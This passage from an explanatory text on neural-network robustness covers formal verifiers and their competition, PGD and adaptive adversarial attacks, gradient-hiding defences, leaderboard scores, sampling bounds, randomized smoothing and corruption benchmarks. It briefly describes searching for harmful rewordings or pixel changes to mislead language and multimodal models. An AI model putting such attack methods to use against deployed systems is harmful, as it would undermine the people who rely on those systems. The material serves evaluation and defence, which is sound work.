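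| 5 | Holds, 1,479 s | Holds, 1,115 s | Holds, 934 s |

The fifteen checks took just over 15 hours, and one proof took more than ten of them. Two of the three failures took seconds, because a single counterexample ends the search, whereas a proof has to exclude every case. Point 1 was slow at both of the larger tolerances. The largest change in confidence there is at least 0.02 but less than 0.03, so both tolerances were probably close to it, and loose bounds seldom settle such cases.

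Five machines working in parallel cut the longest proof from 38,161 to 9,145 seconds and the slow failure at point 1 from 7,548 to 785 seconds. The second speed-up is almost tenfold, which is possible with only five machines because the search can stop as soon as any of them finds a counterexample.

### From Reluplex to the verification competition

The Reluplex figures are now outdated. Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which still includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams submitted verifiers, and one withdrew. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced a seventh competition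 for July 2026 in Lisbon.

Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. With a 3.6-minute limit, most of the Reluplex proofs in the table would have timed out.

The benchmarks now include VGG-16, a large image network with sixteen layers of weights, and classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 categories respectively. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound, and its developers list convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks among the types it supports. This does not establish that verifiers can settle most questions about the benchmark networks, or that anyone has verified a large transformer. *Differential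 Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* states that local robustness verifiers scale to thousands of neurons. One competitor, NNV, has an extra method for larger networks, but it offers only probabilistic guarantees.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong, so the scoring rules penalise errors heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. If two programs give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A program that gives a false proof therefore loses points only if another program finds an input that refutes it.

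### Comparing two copies of a network

To check global robustness, a verifier encodes two copies of the network, one with input x₁ and the other with input x₂. It requires the inputs to be within δ of each other and searches for a pair for which the network's confidence in some label differs by ε or more.

Katz and colleagues give two reasons why checking consistency everywhere takes longer than a local check. The second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs can now be anywhere in a large region, so fewer ReLUs are certain to be active or inactive. In the toy detector, the local check around (0.5, 0.5) with a radius of 0.1 had one undecided ReLU and therefore two cases. If both inputs can range from −1 to 1, both ReLUs are undecided in both copies, giving four undecided ReLUs and up to 16 cases. In 2017, Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several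 hundred neurons, but consistency everywhere only for networks with a few dozen.

Much of the later progress comes from bounding the difference between the copies directly. Over the range from −1 to 1, the toy detector's output can be anything from 0 to 2, so comparing the two output ranges only shows that the outputs differ by at most 2. If the two inputs are within 0.1 of each other, *a* and *b* can each differ by at most 0.2 between the copies. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, and splitting into cases can lower the bound to that value.

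Many of these verifiers check labels, so they also need a way around the impossibility proof. Athavale and colleagues, whose definition exempts low-confidence answers, used an existing verifier, Marabou, on the two-copy problem. Marabou cannot handle softmax, the function with exponentials that turns a network's scores into confidences between 0 and 1, so they replaced softmax with linear pieces that enclose it. They also used binary search to find the lowest confidence threshold at which a network passes.

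Athavale and colleagues' method was the first of its kind, but *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* reports that they tested it only on networks with at most 15 ReLUs. The error in its softmax approximation grows with the number of labels. With five labels, the error can reach 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough to produce false alarms.

### Searching for the threshold

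In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) avoid softmax by measuring confidence as the winning score's lead over the next highest score. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest lead such that no input with at least that lead changes its label under a given kind of perturbation. The perturbation may be a small adjustment to every pixel or one of six visible alterations, such as a shift in brightness, a sideways movement of the image or a dark patch.

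VHAGaR computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest safe lead. If it finds an image that has a lead of 5 and still changes its label, the safe lead must be above 5, and if it proves that no image with a lead of 8 can change its label, the safe lead is at most 8. It can stop at any time and report both bounds. It encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and speeds up the search with attacks and with links that it discovers between neurons.

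Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, with a three-hour limit. The average gap between its upper and lower bounds on the required lead was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. In one test, which placed a black 3×3-pixel square in the centre of the image, VHAGaR found the exact lead that prevents a "2" from being classified as a "3". Sampling gave a lead only a third as large, so relying on it would mean trusting classifications that the square can change.

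A gap of 1.9 is hard to judge without knowing the networks' leads on real images, since a safe lead is of little use if few real images reach it. The calculation also includes every possible array of pixels, most of which look like noise. Any meaningless pattern that has a large lead but changes its label easily raises the safe lead for everything else. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say they could in theory restrict the property to meaningful images, but that this would require a formal description of such images, which generally does not exist.

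### Tracking differences through larger networks

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (June 2026) presents a verifier called TwoSafe. A zonotope is a set of points defined by a centre and a list of directions. Each point is the centre plus a multiple, between −1 and 1, of each direction. Weighted sums turn one zonotope exactly into another. Only ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative require an approximation, which adds a new direction.

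TwoSafe propagates three zonotopes, one for each copy of the network and one for the difference between the copies. The inputs to the two copies share one large component, which ranges over almost the whole input region, and each also has its own small component of size up to δ/2. This covers exactly the pairs of inputs that lie in the region and within δ of each other. When TwoSafe has to split a problem, it splits these components rather than the input region, because splitting the region would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

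The table gives results for δ = 0.001 and a two-hour limit. The property is Athavale and colleagues' requirement that an answer with confidence above κ must not change.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | κ | TwoSafe | Athavale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | Proof, 1.3 s | Proof, 2.2 s |
| Particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | Proof, 0.7 s | False alarm |
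| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | Proof, 6,742 s | Timeout |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | Proof, 1.4 s | Out of memory |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The activity network is the largest of the four, but TwoSafe verified it in under two seconds without any splits. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier. The ACAS Xu network, which has fewer ReLUs but more layers, took almost two hours. When TwoSafe also allowed a change to an unsure answer, it could lower κ for ACAS Xu to 0.6, but needed 168,798 splits.

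For the activity network, the region is the full range of all 561 inputs, so this is consistency everywhere, although a δ of 0.001 is only 1/2000 of each sensor's range. With δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a genuine counterexample, even though changes to unsure answers were allowed.

The ACAS Xu proof is much weaker than it looks in the table, because it covers only part of the operating range and confines three of the five inputs to narrow bands. TwoSafe's routine check also found no input in that region with a confidence above κ. There may be none, in which case the proof applies to none of the network's answers.

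*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, from August 2026, applies the tolerance ε of Katz and colleagues to one output. Its verifier, SABRE, starts with the bounds of an older program called RaVeN and splits a problem only when those bounds are too loose. It splits on which of the two copies of the network has the larger value at a neuron, whereas earlier programs split on whether the neuron is active. In a tiny example, the earlier kind of split limited the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15, and the new kind limited it to between −0.067 and 0.15.

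The tests consisted of 817 questions about networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits of seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN settled 115 of the questions and SABRE another 204, leaving 61% unsettled. Together they settled 47% of the ACAS Xu questions (109 of 230) but only 21% of those about the CIFAR-10 photographs (33 of 158). On the photographs, ordinary splitting settled 31 additional questions and SABRE 23, a difference that arose mainly at the smallest δ.

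For ACAS Xu, the region was the operating range in the original benchmark. For images, it was a small box around one image, in which no pixel could differ from the original by more than 12/256. The results include networks with thousands of neurons only because this box was tiny. Such a proof compares all pairs of images in the box, which is more than local robustness does, but it still covers only images close to the original. No verifier described here has established consistency over all possible images for a photograph classifier with thousands of neurons.

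### What a proof leaves open

A proof of local robustness does not show that the network's answer is correct, as the taxiway example illustrated. The ACAS Xu properties about distant and approaching intruders do check correctness, because people could write the correct advice as constraints on five numbers, which nobody can do for "this image contains a runway" and its pixels. Katz and colleagues regard finding a specification to check as a key challenge in verification, and local robustness is appealing partly because it can be defined for any network without one.

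The proof also depends on how the property being checked measures distance. Brightening an image by a fifth of the full range changes every pixel by 0.2, about four times the size of the boxes in the SABRE tests, but any viewer still sees the same scene. The visible alterations in VHAGaR are a sensible response. However, they help with abnormal inputs and not with unknown ones, because someone has to choose each alteration and write it as a formula first.

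The network in the proof can also differ from the one that runs in service. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the 2025 competition, some verifiers reported network outputs that differed from those of onnxruntime, the program that the organisers used to run the networks. Rounding may be one cause. Kaulen and colleagues decided to discard the reported outputs and recompute them. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, state that its bounds allow for rounding, but an aircraft's computer may use a compressed version of the network with much coarser numbers.

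Engineers can sometimes bridge this gap with a second proof. *Differential Zonotopes* mentions a verifier, QEBVerif, that bounds how far a network's outputs can move when engineers round its internal numbers. In the toy example, the highest possible output was 1.2 and the limit was 1.25, so the proof would still hold for a rounded network whose outputs differ from the original's by less than 0.05. If the margin were only a millionth, much smaller differences could invalidate the proof.

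Finally, a proof applies only to inputs in the stated region, and only to the numbers that reach the network. If an aircraft's speed sensor freezes at its last reading, the network receives a normal value. Every ACAS Xu property still holds for that value, but the advice may be wrong for the aircraft's true speed. A similar limit applies to the lorry carrying traffic lights. A proof of consistency over all images would include the lorry's image, but it would guarantee only that slightly different pictures of the lorry get similar scores, and the car might still brake for the lights in every one of them.

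## Attacks, sampling and rewording

Many networks are far too large for a verifier, but engineers can still run them on altered inputs and see whether the answers change. They can search for a harmful alteration, which is called an attack, or draw alterations at random. With a language model, they can also reword the question.

### How an attack searches

Checking every alteration is impossible even for a tiny image. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of a single handwritten digit at more than 10²⁰⁰. Most attacks therefore adjust the image using the gradient, a list of slopes showing how quickly the network's error, called the loss, rises as each pixel gets brighter. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's internal numbers, which an attack leaves unchanged.

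The standard method, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats four steps. In the version for p = ∞, where δ limits the change at each pixel, they are:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than δ from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Run the network on the result. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

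*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a program for automated testing, uses δ = 8/255, η = 2/255 and 100 repetitions for small colour photographs.

For example, the toy detector from the account of verifiers answers "runway" whenever ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is below 1.25. An attack starting from (0.5, 0.5), with δ = 0.15 and η = 0.05, follows the gradient towards higher values of both inputs. It moves to (0.55, 0.55), (0.6, 0.6) and then (0.65, 0.65), where the sum is 1.3 and the answer changes to "no runway".

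Anyone can confirm this failure by running the detector on (0.65, 0.65). A failed attack is much less informative because it can give the same result whether or not a counterexample exists. If the attacker had stopped after two steps, the search would have ended at (0.6, 0.6) with an output of 1.2, one step short of a counterexample. With δ = 0.1, the search also ends at (0.6, 0.6), but the verifier proved that no counterexample exists in that case.

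Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that withstand every change within δ, and Wang and colleagues classify it the same way. A better attack can only lower this bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with one network and 50 photographs in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with downloadable models. The network classified 46 of the unaltered photographs correctly. A simple PGD attack left 29 correct, and two stronger attacks, run one after the other, left 27 and then 26.

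Mu and Lim point out another problem with comparing networks in this way. Developers often train a network on attacked images, which may make it resist that kind of attack better than others, so the ranking under one attack may differ from the ranking by true robustness.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Some defences stop an attack by making the gradient useless. Suppose the toy detector first rounds each input to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to (0.5, 0.5) now has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at its starting point. But (0.65, 0.65) still gives 1.3. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and reach the same failure in three steps.

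*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found this weakness in seven of nine defences newly accepted by a leading conference. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding; random changes to the network or its input; and long chains of repeated computation in which the gradient becomes far too large or too small.

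A white-box attack uses the network's internal numbers, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats a defence that withstands white-box attacks but not black-box ones as probably hiding its gradients, since the black-box attack's success shows that harmful changes still exist. *Auto-ART* checks for this before its main tests and flags a gap of more than 0.15 between the two results.

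Researchers had similar success against other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that they had earlier evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and later broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. Each time they used adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. An early leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes four published defences that classified 89% to 94% of unaltered photographs correctly but no more than 1.35% under attack. *Position* (2025) argues that even certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and observes that an attacker needs only one route that the defender has not covered.

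Attacks can also be implemented incorrectly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an attack said to leave a defence with almost no robustness had changed pixels by up to 160/255, twenty times the agreed limit of 8/255. Attacks that kept to the limit still succeeded on some images, but many of those altered images also misled people. This casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows.

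### Scores on the leaderboard

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks that users don't need to tune. The *RobustBench* paper reports that, for almost every defence in a large study, AutoAttack gave a more accurate and usually lower robustness figure than the original publication. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

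Croce and colleagues restrict which defences they accept because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to each defence. The network must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no internal optimisation procedure. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

The best published scores are:

| Photographs | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
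|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in straight-line distance | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinarily trained networks score 0.00% under attack on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet. Most of the leading networks' improvement comes from adversarial training, which alters the training images with attacks and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 reached 44.04% on the first CIFAR-10 test.

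The leading models are not very recent. Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 leaderboard models in *VanillaBench*, and the newest for CIFAR-10 dated from 2024. The order at the top is also uncertain. Croce and colleagues place one network second with 73.10%, but Bunzel gives it 75.28%, which would put it first.

Bunzel mainly studied how much accuracy these networks lose on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 averaged 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary ones of the same design, the average loss ranged from 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with straight-line distance to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

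All these scores depend heavily on the radius. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. A score of 73.71% at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of robustness at 16/255.

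AutoAttack can also miss failures. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add "dummy" labels to the real ones. A standard attack is designed only to push the correct label out of first place, and the easiest replacement is a dummy label. The attack then records a success and stops, even though this does the defender no harm. As a result, the defence's score overstates its robustness.

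Accuracy under attack is still much higher than the accuracy anyone can prove. The leaderboard's best score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is more than twice the 35.3% that certification methods reached, although the two figures come from different networks.

### Random sampling

Attacks look for the worst change. Random sampling estimates how common harmful changes are.

Let q be the share of perturbations within δ that change the detector's answer for one image. A tester draws n perturbations independently and runs the detector on each. The probability that none of them changes the answer is

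(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose the tester draws 3,000 perturbations and sees no change. If q, the probability that a perturbation changes the output, were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be smaller for any larger q. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that q is at most about 0.1%. This means that, whatever the true q, a tester who follows this procedure will state a bound that is too low no more than 5% of the time.

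The rule of three gives a 95% bound of about 3/n after n clean draws. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean draws, whatever the size of the network.

When some draws do change the answer, a tester can use the exact binomial test that Mu and Lim recommend. To check whether the failure rate is at most κ after k failures in n draws, the tester computes the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the rate were exactly κ:

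Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) κⁱ(1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. If the sum is 5% or less, the test supports a rate of at most κ. With k = 0 the formula reduces to the one above. With two failures in 30 draws and κ = 1%, the sum is 99.67%, so the result gives no support at all for a rate below 1%.

Mu and Lim use this last example to criticise an older approximation, but that approximation leads to the same conclusion. It puts the failure rate at 1.53% or more, so the tester has no grounds for claiming a rate below 1%.

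Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how often the detector runs. At 30 images per second, a failure rate of 0.1% means one wrong answer about every 33 seconds. The bound applies only to the kind of perturbation the tester drew. Uniform random changes to each pixel are easy to generate, but the noise of a real camera may be quite different.

Companies use sampling in a less formal way. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. Engineers first set a requirement, which is the largest deviation in the model's behaviour they will tolerate at a given strength of perturbation. They then perturb the whole test set and compare the model's performance with its performance on the original data. If the deviation is slightly too large, they may weaken the perturbation until the model passes.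 This shows how strong a perturbation the model can tolerate, but the model still fails the original requirement. Confiance.ai tried the procedure on tasks such as inspecting welds, but the detailed results are confidential.

### Why an attack can beat a clean sample

A detector can pass any feasible number of random tests and still be easy to attack. For example, the "runway" score might lead by 5 on a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, and brightening a pixel by one unit might raise that lead by 1 for some pixels and lower it by 1 for the rest.

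If a tester changes every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.01, the 10,000 small effects mostly cancel. The lead typically moves by about 0.58, which is 0.01/√3 (the standard deviation of one pixel's change) multiplied by √10,000. The answer changes only if the lead falls by 5, nearly nine times as much. The chance of that is about two in a billion billion, so 3,000 draws will almost certainly not include one that changes the answer.

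The attacker moves every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. A change of 0.0005 per pixel, one-twentieth of what the tester allowed, is enough to erase the lead, because 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5.

The tester is right that fewer than 0.1% of perturbations are harmful, and the actual share is far lower. But that share is the wrong measure for anyone who expects an attacker. The cancelling of small effects may also help explain the results of Szegedy and colleagues with their digit reader.

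### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a worst-case guarantee if the system itself uses random noise. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the detector makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels every copy, and the detector outputs the most common label.

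Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that the network labels "runway". If p is more than one half, the vote stays "runway" for every image within a straight-line distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share p of the bell curve to lie below it. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 3.09 for 99.9%.

The guarantee works because an attacker who moves an image by much less than σ leaves the set of likely noisy copies mostly unchanged, so the vote cannot change much, whatever the network does. In the margin rule, Φ⁻¹(p) serves as the lead, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, a limit that can be found without analysing the network's layers.

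For the 10,000-pixel detector, noise with σ = 0.02 gives the lead a standard deviation of 2. The lead of 5 is 2.5 standard deviations, so p is 99.4% and the certified radius is 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05. The successful attack was at a straight-line distance of 0.0005 × √10,000, which is also 0.05. The certified radius therefore equals the distance to the nearest failure, because the lead in this example changes at a constant rate. For a real network, the certified radius is usually smaller than that distance.

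Nobody can test every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample, which makes the certificate probabilistic. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the label "runway", p is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, and the radius is 3.09σ. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.77. An attacker could reach that distance by changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 3.5/255. More noise allows a larger radius, but the network makes more mistakes because it has to recognise much noisier pictures.

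The certificate covers only the vote, not the underlying network, so an aircraft would have to run the network thousands of times for each image to keep it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* calls this extra computation a serious drawback and adds that the certified radii are typically smaller than changes a person would not notice. Mu and Lim add that such methods mostly work only for straight-line distance.

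### Sampling over the whole input distribution

Sampling around one runway image measures robustness only around that image. Mu and Lim extend sampling to all the inputs that a model is likely to receive. Their measure, tower robustness, is the probability that the model answers correctly on an image drawn at random from the input distribution and then randomly perturbed within δ. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which this overall probability equals the average of the probabilities around each image.

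Drawing one perturbation for each of many images would give an unbiased estimate. Mu and Lim want a guaranteed minimum as well, and they obtain it in three stages:

1. For each test image, sample perturbations and use the exact binomial test to decide whether the failure rate around that image is at most κ. The test may be wrong with a probability of up to α.
2. Count the share s of images that pass, and reduce it to (s − α)/(1 + α) to allow for wrong test results.
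3. Multiply by 1 − κ, because up to a share κ of the perturbations around a passing image may still cause errors. Images that fail the test count as zero.

If 95% of the images pass with κ = α = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.99 × (0.95 − 0.01)/1.01, or about 92.1%. If a verifier has already proved some images robust, the engineers can count those as passing and sample only around the others. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on tower robustness, because the model classifies a certified image correctly under every perturbation within δ.

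Mu and Lim applied the method to networks from six training methods, using 10,000 test images each of handwritten digits (δ = 1/10) and CIFAR-10 photographs (δ = 8/255). On CIFAR-10, the network trained with CVaR had the highest lower bound, just over 90.6%. CVaR concentrates training on the worst of a set of random perturbations instead of searching for the single worst one. PGD adversarial training came second with slightly over 80%. A network trained to be easy to certify had one of the lowest bounds, even with sampling.

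The lower bound depends on κ and α as well as on the network. With both at 0.1, the default in the experiments, even a network that passed on every image would get a lower bound of only 73.6% (0.9 × 0.9/1.1). The 90.6% must therefore come from smaller values, and a low bound may reflect a coarse test instead of a poor network. Mu and Lim see this dependence as an advantage, because developers can no longer improve their scores by choosing more lenient settings, as they could with earlier probabilistic measures.

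"Global" in the paper's title refers to this average over likely inputs, so the result gives no information about kinds of image missing from the test set.

### Rewording questions for language models

Everything so far relies on a distance between inputs. No agreed distance exists for text. Consider this question to a language model:

"Runway 27 is closed until 18:00. A flight lands at 17:30. May it use runway 27?"

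Adding "not" before "closed" changes only a few characters but reverses the right answer. The rewording "Runway 27 reopens at six in the evening. Can an aircraft arriving half an hour earlier land on it?" shares few words with the original but has the same answer. The first change is small and the second is large when measured by the number of changed letters or words, but a tester needs a measure that ranks them the other way round.

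Testers therefore replace the radius δ with a list of alterations that should leave the answer alone. In software testing, a rule that links a change of input to an expected change of output, or to no change, is a metamorphic property. One of the Confiance.ai tools that Awadid and Robert describe checks such properties for other kinds of model. For a language model, the usual alterations are:

- **Rewording.** The tester asks the same question with other words or in another order.
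- **Format.** The tester swaps the order of multiple-choice options, replaces the letters A and B with numbers, or moves a line break.
- **Irrelevant details.** The tester changes the flight's name or adds that the aircraft is blue.

Changing a relevant number tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. If the landing time moves from 17:30 to 18:30, the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", and a model that still answers "no" has failed. Including such questions helps detect a model that always answers "no".

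A sound test also needs two controls. Someone has to check that each rewording keeps the meaning, because a careless paraphrase can make a correct model look inconsistent. The tester should also ask the identical question several times, because many language models choose their words partly at random. If the answer changes in 2% of identical repeats and 3% of rewordings, the new wording can account for only about one percentage point.

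The rule of three still applies, but only to the kind of rewordings that were sampled. If a tester has another language model write 3,000 rewordings at random and none changes the answer, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 0.1% among the rewordings that this second model tends to write. If it mostly writes polite, grammatical sentences, the bound does not apply to messages from a hurried user who misspells half the words.

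A tester can also search for harmful wordings instead of drawing them at random. This is more awkward than with images, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts as a pixel's brightness can. The tester has to swap whole words or characters and try again, sometimes using gradients to find promising swaps. If a language model also accepts images, the tester can adjust pixels instead. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence for such models combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

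### Worst-case and average figures

Networks trained with PGD adversarial training can score much lower under attack than under random changes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2018 network mentioned above kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. For a network trained by the same method, Mu and Lim's lower bound for the average case was slightly over 80%. The two networks may differ in other ways, but the figures are compatible. An attacker can find a change that produces a wrong answer for more than half of the photographs, but such changes are rare enough that random ones seldom produce an error.

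In an extreme case, a network that fails for one perturbation in a thousand around every image would have an average robustness of 99.9% and a worst-case robustness of 0%. The average is more useful for judging how the network handles random sensor noise, and the worst case for judging how it handles an attacker who can choose the perturbation.

The same distinction matters for rewording tests, where average accuracy can hide it. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a language model in ten wordings each, and 900 of the 1,000 answers are right. The model may have answered 90 questions correctly in every wording and the other ten in none. It then lacks some knowledge but is perfectly stable, and its accuracy on the worst wording of each question is still 90%. Or it may have answered every question correctly in nine of the ten wordings, in which case its accuracy on the worst wording is zero.

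The worst-case figure also depends on the number of wordings tested. If each wording independently had a 1% chance of producing an error, 90% of the questions would have no errors across ten wordings, but only 37% would have none across a hundred. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same list of wordings, or at least the same number from the same source.

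## Experiments with abnormal inputs

Engineers can anticipate abnormal inputs, so they can produce them deliberately and measure how well the system still performs. Such an experiment tests global robustness directly because it measures how many answers are correct rather than how many stay the same.

In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) argue that assessing a model's robustness requires specifying which changes in input it has to withstand and how much performance it may lose. A model that helps doctors make decisions should be allowed a much smaller loss than a spam filter.

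### Planning a test

A test of the runway detector could have four steps:

1. List the conditions, such as fog, a dirty lens, a frozen camera image and airports missing from the training data.
2. Produce or simulate each condition at several strengths.
3. Run the detector with and without the condition.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the tolerance in the specification.

Suppose the detector finds the runway in 99% of clear images, and in 98%, 97%, 90% and 60% as the fog thickens through four levels. If a drop of up to three percentage points is acceptable, the detector passes at the first two levels and fails at the other two. The operator then knows how thick the fog can get before the crew can no longer rely on the detector.

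Testing at only one strength can be misleading. A second detector might score 96%, 95%, 93% and 88% at the same four levels. It is worse than the first in light fog but far better in thick fog, so someone who tested only in light fog would choose the wrong detector for bad weather. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the same condition gets only slightly stronger.

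To simulate a sensor failure, testers feed the system the values that a broken sensor would produce, a method called fault injection. To simulate poor image quality, they use a program to add noise, blur or artificial snow to existing images. Each altered image keeps its label, and testers compare the system's results on it with those on the original.

Robustness to new places and times is harder to test, because somebody has to collect new data. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention traffic signs in heavy snow when the training images come from a region where it rarely snows, and hospitals that use different imaging devices. Researchers call any such difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying images,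 and natural if the images are unmodified.

Every such test depends on human choices. Delseny and colleagues point out that even random perturbations come from a range that people defined and that only approximates real-world conditions.

### Injecting faults into a driving system

In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues tested two industrial driving systems, from Nvidia and Baidu, in simulation. They corrupted values inside the systems and checked whether the car still had enough room to stop safely.

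Most faults are harmless because the system soon receives a fresh reading, or because the road ahead is empty. Jha and colleagues therefore used a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults would be dangerous, and when. Their program, DriveFI, found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random fault injection found none.

DriveFI looked for the worst combinations, so the figure of 561 doesn't measure how often a car would fail in service. The cars could also have been unsafe despite the random result, because random sampling easily misses rare failures.

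### ImageNet-C and its error formula

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of image corruption. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each kind is applied at five strengths, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set.

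Thick fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known older network. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five strengths and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

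Here are some invented error rates for fog:

| | No fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 120% |
| AlexNet | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 250% |

The corruption error is 120/250, or 48%. But the new network was already much better without fog. To measure the effect of the fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's error on clean images before dividing. The increases in error sum to 95 points for the new network and 125 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 76%.

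The two measures led to different conclusions about the same networks. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE was 76.7%. Its relative mCE was 105.0%, so corruption increased its errors slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better designs had made networks more accurate but barely more robust to corruption. Some larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

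Developers are not supposed to train on the 15 corruptions. Earlier researchers had found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types, so the score of a network trained on the test corruptions would overstate how well it handles new ones.

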